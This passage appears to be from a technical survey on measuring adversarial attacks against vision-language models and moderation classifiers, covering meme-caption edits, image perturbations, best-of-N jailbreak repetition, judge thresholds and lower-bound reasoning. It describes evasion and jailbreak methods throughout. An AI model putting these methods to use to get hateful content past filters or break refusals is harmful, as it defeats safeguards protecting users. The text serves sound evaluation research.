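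The tests covered seven language models and three kinds of text attack: extracting a hidden system prompt, breaking refusals, and recovering text that a model had been made to forget. Attackers who saw only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its reasoning needed a few dozen.

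For attacks that used each reply to choose the next query, the number of queries fell almost exactly in proportion as the leak grew. It did not fall this way for attacks that worked through paraphrases of a prompt, because they did not use the extra information.

The formula is a good scaling rule but not a true minimum. Suppose T is a yes-or-no fact with even odds and a single reply reveals it completely, so that I(Z;T) is 1 bit. For a 1% chance of failure, the formula demands at least 6.6 queries, when one is plainly enough. Learning a yes-or-no fact never takes more than one bit in total, however certain the attacker wants to be. A correct bound for this case is

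N ≥ (1 − H(p)) / I(Z;T)

where H(p) is the uncertainty that remains when the attacker is wrong with probability p. For p = 1%, this gives 0.92, which fits the single query. The number of queries still falls in proportion to the leak in this version. The log₂(1/p) term describes a different situation, in which each reply is a weak, noisy hint and the attacker has to collect many of them.

The theory also covers only how fast an attacker can learn. If no image within the perturbation budget fools a classifier, no number of queries will find one. Kaneko and Baldwin didn't test images, though the gap between label-only and full-score attacks on image classifiers is consistent with their results. A developer who returns only a verdict makes query attacks need more queries, but this doesn't hinder someone who works offline on a public copy of the encoder.

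### Small edits to the caption

The kind of change the attacker is allowed to make matters as much as its size. In the meme study, Evtimov and colleagues compared their guided search through caption edits with random edits. In most of these tests, they limited the edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the original caption and the new one.

Their limit for light edits was 0.07, presumably as a fraction of the caption's length, since a limit on the number of character edits would have to be at least 1. The skunk meme's caption has 28 characters, so a light edit could change only one.

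| How the attacker chose the edits | Limit | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Search using the classifier under attack | light | 25–30% |
| Search using a similar classifier trained on the same data | light | 16–19% |
| At random | light | 9–15% |
| At random | none | 25–30% |

The last row, where the whole text is scrambled, breaks the study's own rules because people can no longer read the message. Evtimov and colleagues include it as a rough upper limit on what text attacks can do. It isn't a real limit, since the guided search did equally well by changing one or two well-chosen characters and keeping the captions readable.

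An attacker could run the same guided search without full access if they could query the live system and see its scores. If the system returned only labels, the attacker couldn't rank the versions that failed.

### Changing the image and the caption together

An attacker who posts a meme usually controls both the picture and the words. In the meme study, attackers with dataset access who changed both flipped 73% and 67% of correct labels on the two worst-hit classifiers, compared with an average of 44% for image changes alone.

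These figures don't establish that the two changes reinforce each other. If they worked independently, a 44% image attack and a 16–19% text attack would together flip about 53–55% of labels. The rates for the two classifiers were well above that, but the 44% is an average over three classifiers, and these two may have been easier to fool with images. The researchers made the image and the caption separately, then combined them. An attacker who searched for both at once, choosing the caption to suit the altered image, might do better.

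In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Fang, Fang and Wang jointly optimised one pattern to add to any image and one change to add to any prompt. Attacks they developed using the open-weight model LLaVA succeeded 41% of the time on Gemini 2.0, 38% on GPT-4o and 50% on Claude 3.5, while an earlier method stayed below 9%.

The threat model is one reason to be careful with these results. Fang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only send queries and sees no confidence scores, but their method minimises a loss computed from the probability the model gives to the target text. It also shifts the prompt's internal vectors. A person using a commercial assistant can type words but can't shift their vectors, so it's unclear how the text half of the attack could be used on such a system.

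On three of the four open-weight models tested with one image collection, the new attack beats an older one by exactly 5.0 percentage points on each of four tasks, and the older one beats a third attack by exactly 3.0 points on each task. Separate measurements would almost never produce such uniform gaps, so the figures also need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

### Whether noise can stand in for an unskilled attacker

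In the meme study, random noise stood in for unskilled attackers and flipped 5–8% of correct labels. The noise is a good control because it helps show how much the gradient contributes to the other attacks.

Random changes give a weak estimate of what unskilled people can do, because people don't choose their changes at random. Someone who wants to get a hateful meme past a filter understands the insult and can guess which part gives it away. They can crop the picture, cover part of it, write the caption by hand or replace a slur with a euphemism. None of these has to stay within a limit on pixel changes. They can also try again when a post comes down, which is a form of query access that takes no expertise.

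The study's own results suggest a higher figure. Light random edits to the caption, which anyone could type, flipped 9–15% of labels. Rewording the caption might flip more, because these classifiers rely heavily on text.

*HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) tested nine edits that need little technical knowledge and are closer to what people might really do. It used three collections of memes, including the one from the original study. The edits included blurring the caption, adding black and white specks, imitating newspaper print, and placing the word "LOVE" in the picture in letters five pixels high. The classifiers had to read the caption from the image with text-recognition software, as a real moderation system often must. An edit could therefore succeed by making the caption unreadable to the software but not to people.

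The worst edits lowered the classifiers' macro-F1 score by as much as 10%. This score combines missed detections and false alarms, averaged over hateful and harmless memes. This drop can't be compared with the 5–8% for noise, because it is a net figure. Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 memes right, and an edit makes it get 80 of those wrong but 50 of the others right. Accuracy falls by only three points, even though 13% of the correct classifications became wrong.

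The drop shows that simple edits can do real damage without a gradient or access to the classifier. But Aggarwal and colleagues applied a fixed list of edits to every meme, whereas a person would choose an edit to suit the picture. Their classifiers are also from 2023 or earlier. A current vision-language model may read blurred text better and may give more weight to added words, so the size of the effect would probably be different.

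Researchers use noise partly because it doesn't change a meme's message, so they can add it to thousands of images without checking each one. Cropping or rewording a meme can remove the insult, which makes the classifier's new answer correct. To measure how well these changes work as attacks, people have to judge whether each altered meme is still hateful.

### AI agents as a substitute for skill

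The line between skilled and unskilled attackers also depends on what help is available. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can do the work of an expert in adversarial attacks. Each agent received the paper and code for an image classifier defence and had to write a program that produced images to defeat that defence.

The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, which implements similar ideas in a form that is easy to analyse. The most successful agent on the course exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the real defences. A different agent did best on the real defences, breaking 21% of them and 54% of the exercises.

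Some of the defences already had published attacks, but giving an agent the paper that described the attack didn't significantly improve its results, so a lack of ideas was apparently not the main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to real research code being messier and harder to work with than code written for teaching.

These agents used models from early 2025 or earlier. Coding agents have improved a lot since, so current ones could probably score well above 21%. The benchmark covers image classifiers rather than multimodal systems, and breaking a benchmark version of a defence doesn't prove that the best version of it would fail.

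A capable agent gives an unskilled attacker skill but not access to the target system. The agents in the benchmark had the defence's code, whereas someone who asks an agent to attack a private moderation system would still lack that system's weights. On the meme classifiers, gaining skill without access would mean going from 5–8% with random noise to 12–17% with the attack on public image networks.

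Even attackers without an agent can now rely on public tools for much of the skill they need. Zhang and colleagues released the code for their illusions, Suya and colleagues released a collection of attacks that work without the model's weights, and Evtimov and colleagues mention a popular public library of text attacks. With an agent to run the attacks, an unskilled person could use the public meme dataset and object detector to reach the 44–45% success rates, though the detector attack would still need a suitable target picture for each meme.

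## What an attack success rate measures

The attackers who flipped 44–45% of labels with the public dataset or the public object detector didn't flip 44–45% of all memes. In their general formula, Evtimov and colleagues counted a meme only if the classifier had labelled it correctly before the attack:

success rate = Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} / Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is an original meme, xᵢ′ is its altered version and yᵢ is its true label. The expression 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of memes the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and the numerator is the number of those it mislabelled afterwards. The formula excludes the memes that the classifiers mislabelled without any attack, about 40% of the total, so those errors do not count as attack successes.

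Suppose a test set has 1,000 memes. The classifier labels 600 of them correctly, and the attack causes it to mislabel 270 of those. The success rate is 270/600, or 45%. Those 270 memes are 27% of the whole set. If the other 400 memes stay wrong, accuracy falls from 60% to 33%. Someone who counted every wrong answer after the attack would report 67%, although 400 of those 670 errors were already there before the attack.

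The 45% for feature-extractor access may not follow the formula. Evtimov and colleagues give it as a proportion of the 483 memes that had a suitable counterpart, but they don't say whether these include memes the classifier had already mislabelled. If they include such memes, and only changes from right to wrong count as successes, a classifier with 60% accuracy would have labelled about 290 of the 483 correctly, and the formula would give 75% (about 217 of 290). The near-tie between this attacker and the one with the training data (44%) could therefore result from how the rates were calculated.

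### Why 60% accuracy is a weak base

Guessing alone gets half of the test memes right, so a classifier that recognises 20% of them and guesses on the rest would reach 60% accuracy, with 20% from recognition and 40% from luck. The success rate counts the memes that the classifier gets right, and two-thirds of those would be lucky guesses. By the same reasoning, a classifier with 90% accuracy gets 80% right by recognition and 10% by luck, so only one in nine of its correct answers is a guess.

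Real classifiers don't divide memes this neatly, but many of a weak classifier's correct answers are probably close calls, and flipping those is weak evidence about stronger systems. Random noise flipped only 5–8% of the correct answers, though, so they can't all be close calls.

Low accuracy also makes it harder to compare classifiers. The combined attack on image and caption flipped 73% of correct labels on Concat BERT and 67% on MMBT Grid, but each rate covers only the memes that classifier labelled correctly. With accuracies of 58.8% and 62.2%, the two sets could share as little as 21% of the test memes. A fairer comparison would use only memes that both classifiers labelled correctly.

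### Goal and budget

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether the goal is targeted or untargeted. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for several attacks on four commercial models. On Claude 3.5, M-Attack had a targeted success rate of only 3.5%, the share of cases in which Claude described the chosen target picture. Its untargeted rate was 53.2%, the share in which Claude's description no longer matched the original picture.

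The perturbation budget can matter just as much. M-Attack's developers, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported these targeted success rates:

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

A study that stopped at 8/255 would have found Claude 3.5 almost immune. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 also changes with the budget, from 15 points at 4/255 to 36 at 8/255 and 17 at 16/255.

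### Judges and thresholds

Anyone can check whether an attack changed a meme classifier's label, but a vision-language model answers in sentences, so researchers need a way to decide whether an answer counts as a success. They usually use a simple word search or another language model, which they call the judge.

Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Con Instruction*, scored the same jailbreak attacks in three ways. FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request inside an image, was tested against the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 on 500 harmful questions. Its success rate was 86.4% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted, 78.6% with an established judge, StrongREJECT, and 73.4% with the team's own judge, which also required the answer to be relevant and to contain real harmful content. A search for refusal phrases would count even an irrelevant answer, such as a description of a chequered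 fabric, as a successful jailbreak, because it contains no refusal phrase.

The choice of judge affects some models' rates more than others. For the same attack on the 34B version of InternVL, the three rates were 46.4%, 44.6% and 40.8%, a spread of about 6 points instead of 13. The team's own judge is also imperfect. It agreed with the human annotators, who were two of the paper's authors, on nearly 88% of responses.

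When an attack aims for a wrong description, the judge usually scores the description's similarity to the target from 0 to 1, and the researchers choose a pass mark. M-Attack's pass mark was 0.3, while Li, Xu and colleagues chose 0.5. Their instructions to the judge describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar" and scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. If M-Attack's judge used the scale similarly, some of the attack's reported successes were descriptions that shared only a general theme with the target.

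*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) shows how much the pass mark alone can change a success rate. In six tests on commercial models, M-Attack's success rates ranged from 2.1% to 22.4% with a pass mark of 0.8, and from 0.2% to 6.4% with a pass mark of 0.9. The average similarity scores are identical in both sets of results, so both evidently come from the same answers.

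A success rate based on keyword matches also depends on the threshold chosen. When Li, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack on GPT-4o, 82% of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the target picture's keywords, 54% matched at least half and 13% matched all of them. The headline rate for the same attack, based on the similarity judge, was 95%.

### One attempt or the best of several

Some studies give the attacker one attempt at each goal, while others count a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

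1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% over 20 attempts and 99.4% over 100. The increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the model is equally vulnerable to each one.

Attempts are rarely independent, however, because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of attempts on average. If every request has the same 20% chance, ten attempts at each raise the success rate to 89%. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 20% after ten attempts. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the single-attempt average alone.

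Two models can have similar success rates on a single attempt but different rates over several. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak technique, to several language models. Vicuna, an open-weight model, complied in 32.4% of single attempts and GPT-3.5 in 31.3%. When the best of several attempts counted, the rates were 83% for Vicuna and 56% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's refusals were apparently more consistent, so repeating a failed request was less likely to help.

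With images, the outcome of one attempt can fully determine the next. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same file, uploading a failed image again achieves nothing. An attacker can make a new version each time, but versions made on the same surrogate models will tend to fail together if the target doesn't share the surrogates' weaknesses. The formula also leaves out the consequences that failed attempts may have, such as account suspension after repeated violations.

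In all of Geng and colleagues' rates for image jailbreaks, a request counts as a success if any of five responses was harmful, so FigStep's 73.4% on LLaVA doesn't measure how often a single response was harmful. That rate could be anywhere from about 23%, if every request was equally likely to succeed, to 73.4%, if each request either always or never succeeded.

### When two success rates can be compared

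*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. The paper treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success. By its criteria, two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its own probability accurately ("measurement validity"). The paper's examples are text jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to images.

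One published study, for example, compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

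However, GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight from each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The two success rates measure different things, so testing more requests wouldn't make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using the different strings it produces during its search.

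They then tested how much the settings mattered, using 100 harmful requests and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. The rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. The rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for one response, but over 49 attempts, many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once.

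Simple repetition can therefore succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88% with about 50 attempts per request, and the baseline had reached 31% with one response per request. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend requiring any new attack scored on its best attempt to beat plain repetition. They suggest Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt before each attempt, as a stronger baseline.

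Even when the underlying probabilities are comparable, the judge can distort the measured rates. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, the measured success rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The first system then looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. Similarly, two judges often labelled Claude 2.1's safe answers as harmful but rarely made this error with other models.

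The test items can also fail to represent what the researchers want to measure. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it has done nothing unsafe. The problem is milder in the meme study, where annotators disagreed with about 15% of the official labels. Some of the flips counted as errors may therefore have moved the classifier to a label that a reasonable person would choose.

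### Conflicting figures for M-Attack

In March 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues measured M-Attack's success on commercial models at about 8% for the targeted goal and 36% for the untargeted one. Its developers had reported targeted rates of up to 95%. The lower figures are averages over GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 on photographs from Flickr30K, a collection in which people wrote five captions for each picture. The same paper also tested the attack on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition that the developers had used, with quite different results. The targeted rates, in per cent, are:

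| Model | Developers, competition images | 2026 paper, competition images | 2026 paper, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 57.6 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78 | 49.2 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 29 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 | – | 67.6 | 9.8 |

All three tests used a budget of 16/255. On Flickr30K, the attack success rate was highest for GPT-5 among the four models, so GPT-5 isn't the reason for the low average there.

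The drop from the first column to the second probably comes largely from the pass mark, which rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Other differences may have contributed. The developers' main test used 100 images, while the 2026 paper used 1,000 and asked each model for a description of no more than 20 words. The companies may also have changed their models between the two tests. Claude 3.5's rate fell the most in relative terms, and the developers had used a smaller step size for that model. The 2026 paper says it kept each attack's original settings but doesn't say whether they included the smaller step size.

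The pass mark was 0.5 in both of the paper's tests, so it can't explain the further drop on Flickr30K. The pictures changed, and so did the text that the judge compared the descriptions with. On the competition images, the judge compared the model's description of the altered image with the same model's description of the target, but on Flickr30K it used the human captions instead. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that using the captions lowered the rates, because five people notice different things in a picture and one short description can't cover them all.

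This explanation is incomplete, because M-Attack's untargeted rate on GPT-4o also fell, from 91.7% to 36.6%. If human captions are harder to match, they should lower the targeted rate, which counts descriptions that match the target's captions, but raise the untargeted rate, which counts descriptions that no longer match the original's. Captions that were easier to match would have had the reverse effect. Since both rates fell, the attack itself was probably less effective on the Flickr30K pictures, for reasons the paper doesn't test.

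The human captions seem to have distorted the results for Claude 3.5. M-Attack, CoA and AnyAttack differ greatly in strength, but their untargeted rates on that model were almost the same, at 51.6%, 51.4% and 55.4%. CoA almost never produced the target description on any model. Perhaps about half of Claude's descriptions would have fallen below the pass mark even for untouched photographs. The paper gives no rate for untouched photographs, so part of the 36% average may not be due to the attack.

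A third test in the same paper used yes-or-no questions about the pictures. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's targeted rate was 53.7% and its untargeted rate was 38.3%, though targeted rates are usually lower. This test scores the targeted goal with a question about the target picture and the untargeted goal with a question about the original. A model that detects traces of both pictures can answer yes to both questions, which would count as a targeted success and an untargeted failure.

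Li, Xu and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, so they had a reason to want low figures for M-Attack. Unfair treatment of M-Attack wouldn't explain the drop between the two datasets, though, because their own attack's average targeted rate also fell, from 63.4% on the competition images to 19.1% on Flickr30K. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), who also presented a rival attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, got results closer to the middle column. They measured success rates of 23–49% for M-Attack on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using competition images as the originals, a pass mark of 0.5 and 1,000 pairs.

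M-Attack has no single success rate, because the figure depends on the pass mark and the photographs used. The middle column is a better guide than the 95% to how often a model will give roughly the description the attacker wants, because its pass mark requires the description to have the same subject as the target. The Flickr30K results suggest that even this rate may not hold for other photographs.

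If the researchers kept the 2026 answers, re-scoring them with a pass mark of 0.3 would show how much of the fall from 95% to 57.6% on GPT-4o was due to the threshold. Rerunning the attack would be less reliable, because OpenAI may have updated the model since. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) lists what a team needs to keep so that others can reproduce a test on a commercial model: the image pairs, captions, random seeds, model version, settings and raw responses.

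## Why a measured rate is a lower bound, and when it is not

On the classifiers with region features, the attacker with full access flipped 24% of labels, and the attacker with only the object detector flipped 45%. These figures can't both be the most that each attacker could achieve, because anyone who has the whole classifier also has the detector. They are consistent as lower bounds, meaning that each attacker could do at least this well and possibly much better.

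### The argument in premises

The case for reading a success rate this way has four premises:

1. A threat model permits a set of attacks, which are all the procedures the attacker could carry out with the knowledge and actions it allows.
2. The best achievable rate is the supremum of the success rates in that set, meaning the highest rate that any permitted attack reaches or comes arbitrarily close to.
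3. The attack that the researchers tested belongs to the set.
4. The measured rate is the true success rate of the tested attack.

It follows that

best achievable rate = sup { R(a) : a in A } ≥ R(tested attack)

where A is the set of permitted attacks and R(a) is the true success rate of attack a, for one system, one kind of input and one scoring rule. The logic is no deeper than saying that the tallest person in a room is at least as tall as anyone else in it. When the conclusion fails, it is because the tested attack was not really permitted or the measured rate was wrong.

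For attackers who can't see the system, the set should include only procedures they could have chosen for reasons available to them. Some possible program happens to output a working image for every meme, and an attacker without access could run it by luck. If that counted, every attacker would be as strong as one with full access. M-Attack-V2, the recent attack on commercial models, only roughly meets this condition, because its developers used results from commercial models to choose some of its settings.

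### Which other attackers the bound applies to

If a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, the weaker attacker's measured rate is also a lower bound for the stronger one, because the stronger attacker could run the same attack. The table applies this to the attackers in the meme study and to different perturbation budgets, assuming the same goal, inputs and scoring rule.

| Rate measured for | Also a lower bound for | Holds? | Reason |
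|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker without access | Feature-extractor access | Yes | The attacker can ignore the extractor |
| Feature-extractor access | Full access | Yes | The extractor is part of the model |
| Dataset access | Full access | Yes, with enough computing time | The attacker can test any image offline |
| Dataset access | Feature-extractor access | No | Each attacker has something the other lacks |
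| Full access | Any weaker attacker | No | The weaker attacker may be unable to run the attack |
| Budget of 4/255 | Budget of 8/255 | Yes | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

The third row needs its condition because a full-access attacker may not have the training data, which might lead them to a working image they would otherwise miss in limited computing time. With unlimited time, they could find any working image without the data by trying every image within the budget.

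A rate measured with full access is not a lower bound for an attacker with less access. Full-access attacks flipped 98% of correct labels on the grid-feature classifiers, so nearly every meme has an altered version within the budget that fools the classifier. This doesn't show whether someone without access could find that version, so it doesn't narrow the range of rates they could achieve. The attack from public image networks flipped 12–17%, and the best achievable rate for that attacker could be anywhere from there to 100%.

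Several routine checks on robustness tests rely on the same reasoning. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attack with many gradient steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. With no limit on the perturbation, success should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the picture. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that full-access attacks should beat attacks transferred from a similar substitute model. In each case, if the attacker with more options scores lower, the researchers tested that attacker with a poor method.

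### The 24% and the 45%

In the region-feature results, the two-step attack with full access did worse than feature matching with access only to the detector, although Evtimov and colleagues used the same budget for both. An attacker with full access and the same target pictures could run the feature-matching attack unchanged, so the best achievable rate with full access is at least 45% on the 483 memes used to test that attack.

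The 24% rate is still a lower bound for the memes it was measured on. Feature matching appears to be one of the stronger full-access attacks that Evtimov and colleagues thought likely to exist.

Extending the result to the whole test set requires knowing how many memes it contains. Kiela and colleagues put the dataset at exactly 10,000 memes and assigned 10% of them, or 1,000, to the test set. Only 200 of those are harmless memes made by changing the picture, so if each had one hateful partner in the test set, 400 memes would have a counterpart, which is fewer than the figure of 483. Some captions may appear on more than two memes, or some counterparts may be in the training data. Evtimov and colleagues may also have used a different test set, since Kiela and colleagues mention a separate "unseen" one for a competition.

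If the classifier labels 600 of 1,000 memes correctly, the answer still depends on whether the 45% is a share of all 483 memes or only of the roughly 290 the classifier had labelled correctly.

| | 45% of all 483 | 45% of the correct 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels flipped | 217 | 130 |
| Share of all 600 correct labels | 36% | 22% |
| Share if the other attack flips 24% of the rest | 49% | 34% |

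The middle row is the lower bound from feature matching alone, because it counts every meme without a counterpart as a failure. If the 22% is right, it does not raise the lower bound for the whole test set, since the other full-access attack had already reached 24% there. The last row combines the two attacks, using feature matching where a counterpart exists and the other attack everywhere else. It is an estimate rather than a bound, because the other attack's success rate on memes without counterparts might differ from 24%.

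### Choosing the better attack for each meme

A full-access attacker could also run both attacks on every meme, test the results on their own copy of the classifier and post whichever version works. Suppose the two-step attack flips 24% of the matched memes too. If it works only on memes that feature matching also flips, the combined rate stays at 45%. If the two attacks never work on the same meme, it rises to 69%. If their successes are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.76, or about 58%.

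This works only for an attacker who can check the result. Someone with just the detector could match a meme to two different target pictures, but they couldn't tell which version the classifier would accept, so they would have to pick one and post it. If researchers tried both versions and counted a success whenever either worked, the measured rate would overstate how often this attacker succeeds with one post.

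Attackers with query access can check whether a version works, but each check uses a query, and on a social media platform they may have to post the version to check it. A success rate that counts the best of ten versions is therefore a lower bound for an attacker who can submit all ten, but not for one whose account the platform would suspend after the first few.

### Sampling error

A measured rate can be higher than the true one because the researchers happened to test easy cases. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, a rough one-sided 95% lower bound is

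p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.45 and n = 483, the square root is about 0.023, and the bound is about 41%. If only 290 memes counted, the bound would be about 40%. So the best achievable rate with full access on memes like these is probably at least 41%. The rate for the 483 memes themselves needs no such correction, provided the attack and the classifier give the same result every time.

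The formula also assumes that the memes are independent, and these come in groups that share a caption. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for grouped cases:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the memes come in pairs and both memes in a pair always have the same result, ρ is 1 and the 483 memes count as about 242 independent ones. The lower bound then falls to about 40%, so pairing makes little difference in this case.

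Sampling error lowers the bound much more in small tests. Zhang and colleagues' query attack on Amazon's Titan encoder succeeded on 30% of 50 images, which supports a lower bound of only about 19%.

### Successes that should not count

Judges can make mistakes in both directions, but only one of them threatens the lower bound. If a judge misses real successes, the measured rate is too low and still valid as a bound. If it counts failures as successes, the measured rate may exceed anything the attacker can achieve. Suppose a judge wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures. Even if it never misses a real success, the true rate is

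(measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

and if it does miss some, the true rate is higher. With a measured rate of 30% and an FPR of 10%, the attack really succeeded at least 22% of the time. At an FPR of 30%, a measured rate of 30% is no evidence of any success at all. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason, because an attack can exploit weaknesses in an automated judge instead of in the model.

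The meme study could tell whether a label had changed without using a judge, but it relied on the official labels, and annotators disagreed with about 15% of those. If 15% of the flips moved a meme to its correct label, the measured rate would fall from 45% to about 38%.

An attack can also succeed by making a change that the threat model forbids. If an altered skunk photograph looks like roses to people, the meme is no longer an insult and the classifier correctly labels it harmless. The perturbation budget is meant to prevent such changes, but a large one may still allow them. To get a valid lower bound, researchers would have to show people a sample of the successful images and discard those whose meaning had changed.

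The scrambled captions in the meme study also broke this rule, so their 25–30% rate is not a lower bound for an attacker who has to keep the text readable. It isn't an upper bound either, because random scrambling is only one of the attacks possible with unlimited edits.

Other attacks use actions that the attacker in question cannot take. For example, Fang and colleagues' attack on commercial models shifts the prompt's internal vectors, which someone using a commercial assistant cannot do directly. The attack's 38–50% success rates are not a lower bound for that person unless they can turn the shifts into words to type.

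### The best of many attacks

Researchers often try several versions of an attack and report the one that did best. That version's score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 40%, and each is tested on a fresh set of 100 images. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the best of the 20 will average about 49%, nine points above the true rate.

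Testing all 20 versions on the same images usually reduces the effect, because an easy set of images helps every version, but doesn't eliminate it. The simple remedy is to choose the version on one set of images and measure it on another. Researchers who have only one set can widen the margin of error instead. If the 45% on memes had been the best of 20 versions, the wider margin would reduce the lower bound from 41% to about 39%.

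This differs from a full-access attacker choosing the better attack for each meme. That attacker can choose the same way for any new meme, so the choice is part of the attack and doesn't bias the measured rate. The exception is a system that answers partly at random. An image that fooled it in one of 20 offline tests may fail when the attacker posts it, so researchers need to test the chosen image again.

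### Systems that change after the test

A success rate applies only to the version of the system that the researchers tested. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images with GPT-4o but on only 52–61% with the GPT-6 models in the larger test. The 99% was therefore not a lower bound for OpenAI's later models.

Changes to other parts of a product, such as a new filter, a different way of resizing images or a retrained connector, may also stop attacks that used to work. If a change stops only the existing attack images, an attacker who adapts could recover much of the lost success rate. Developers of commercial services may make such changes without announcing them, so the test date and model version are part of the result.

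Applying a rate to different inputs is just as uncertain, because a lower bound for one set of images is only a guess for another. M-Attack's rates fell sharply when Li, Xu and colleagues moved from the competition images to ordinary photographs.

### Failing to find an attack

When no attempt succeeds, the measured rate is zero and the lower bound is empty, since no success rate can be below zero. The result can still limit how often the tested attack works. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is

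(1 − p)^n

If an attack's true success rate is 1%, the chance that n independent attempts all fail first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 failures in a row exclude a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the highest rate still plausible at this level after n straight failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table also shows the chance that a test of each size would miss an attack that works once in a thousand attempts.

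| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible rate (95%) | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

The figures for 520 and 2,100 trials are from Kaur, who chose those trial counts because they are the sizes of two existing collections of test prompts.

A measured rate depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires someone to start again without using anything learned in the first. By the same reasoning, an image attack with 150 gradient steps is one trial per image. If researchers make one image and pair it with 299 harmful requests, the results may depend so heavily on that image that they amount to far fewer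 than 299 independent trials.

A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if it would have failed against a vulnerable system too. Kaur suggests a positive control, which is a run of the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness. Suppose a procedure has a 90% chance of success against a vulnerable system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. A single failure then divides the odds that the system is vulnerable by nine. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five independent failures divide the odds by only about 7.6, because the procedure barely distinguishes the two kinds of system.

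Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments on jailbreak images included something close to a positive control. The images almost never transferred to other models, but they did transfer between nearly identical ones. The method could therefore detect transfer when it occurred, which makes the failures on other models more informative.

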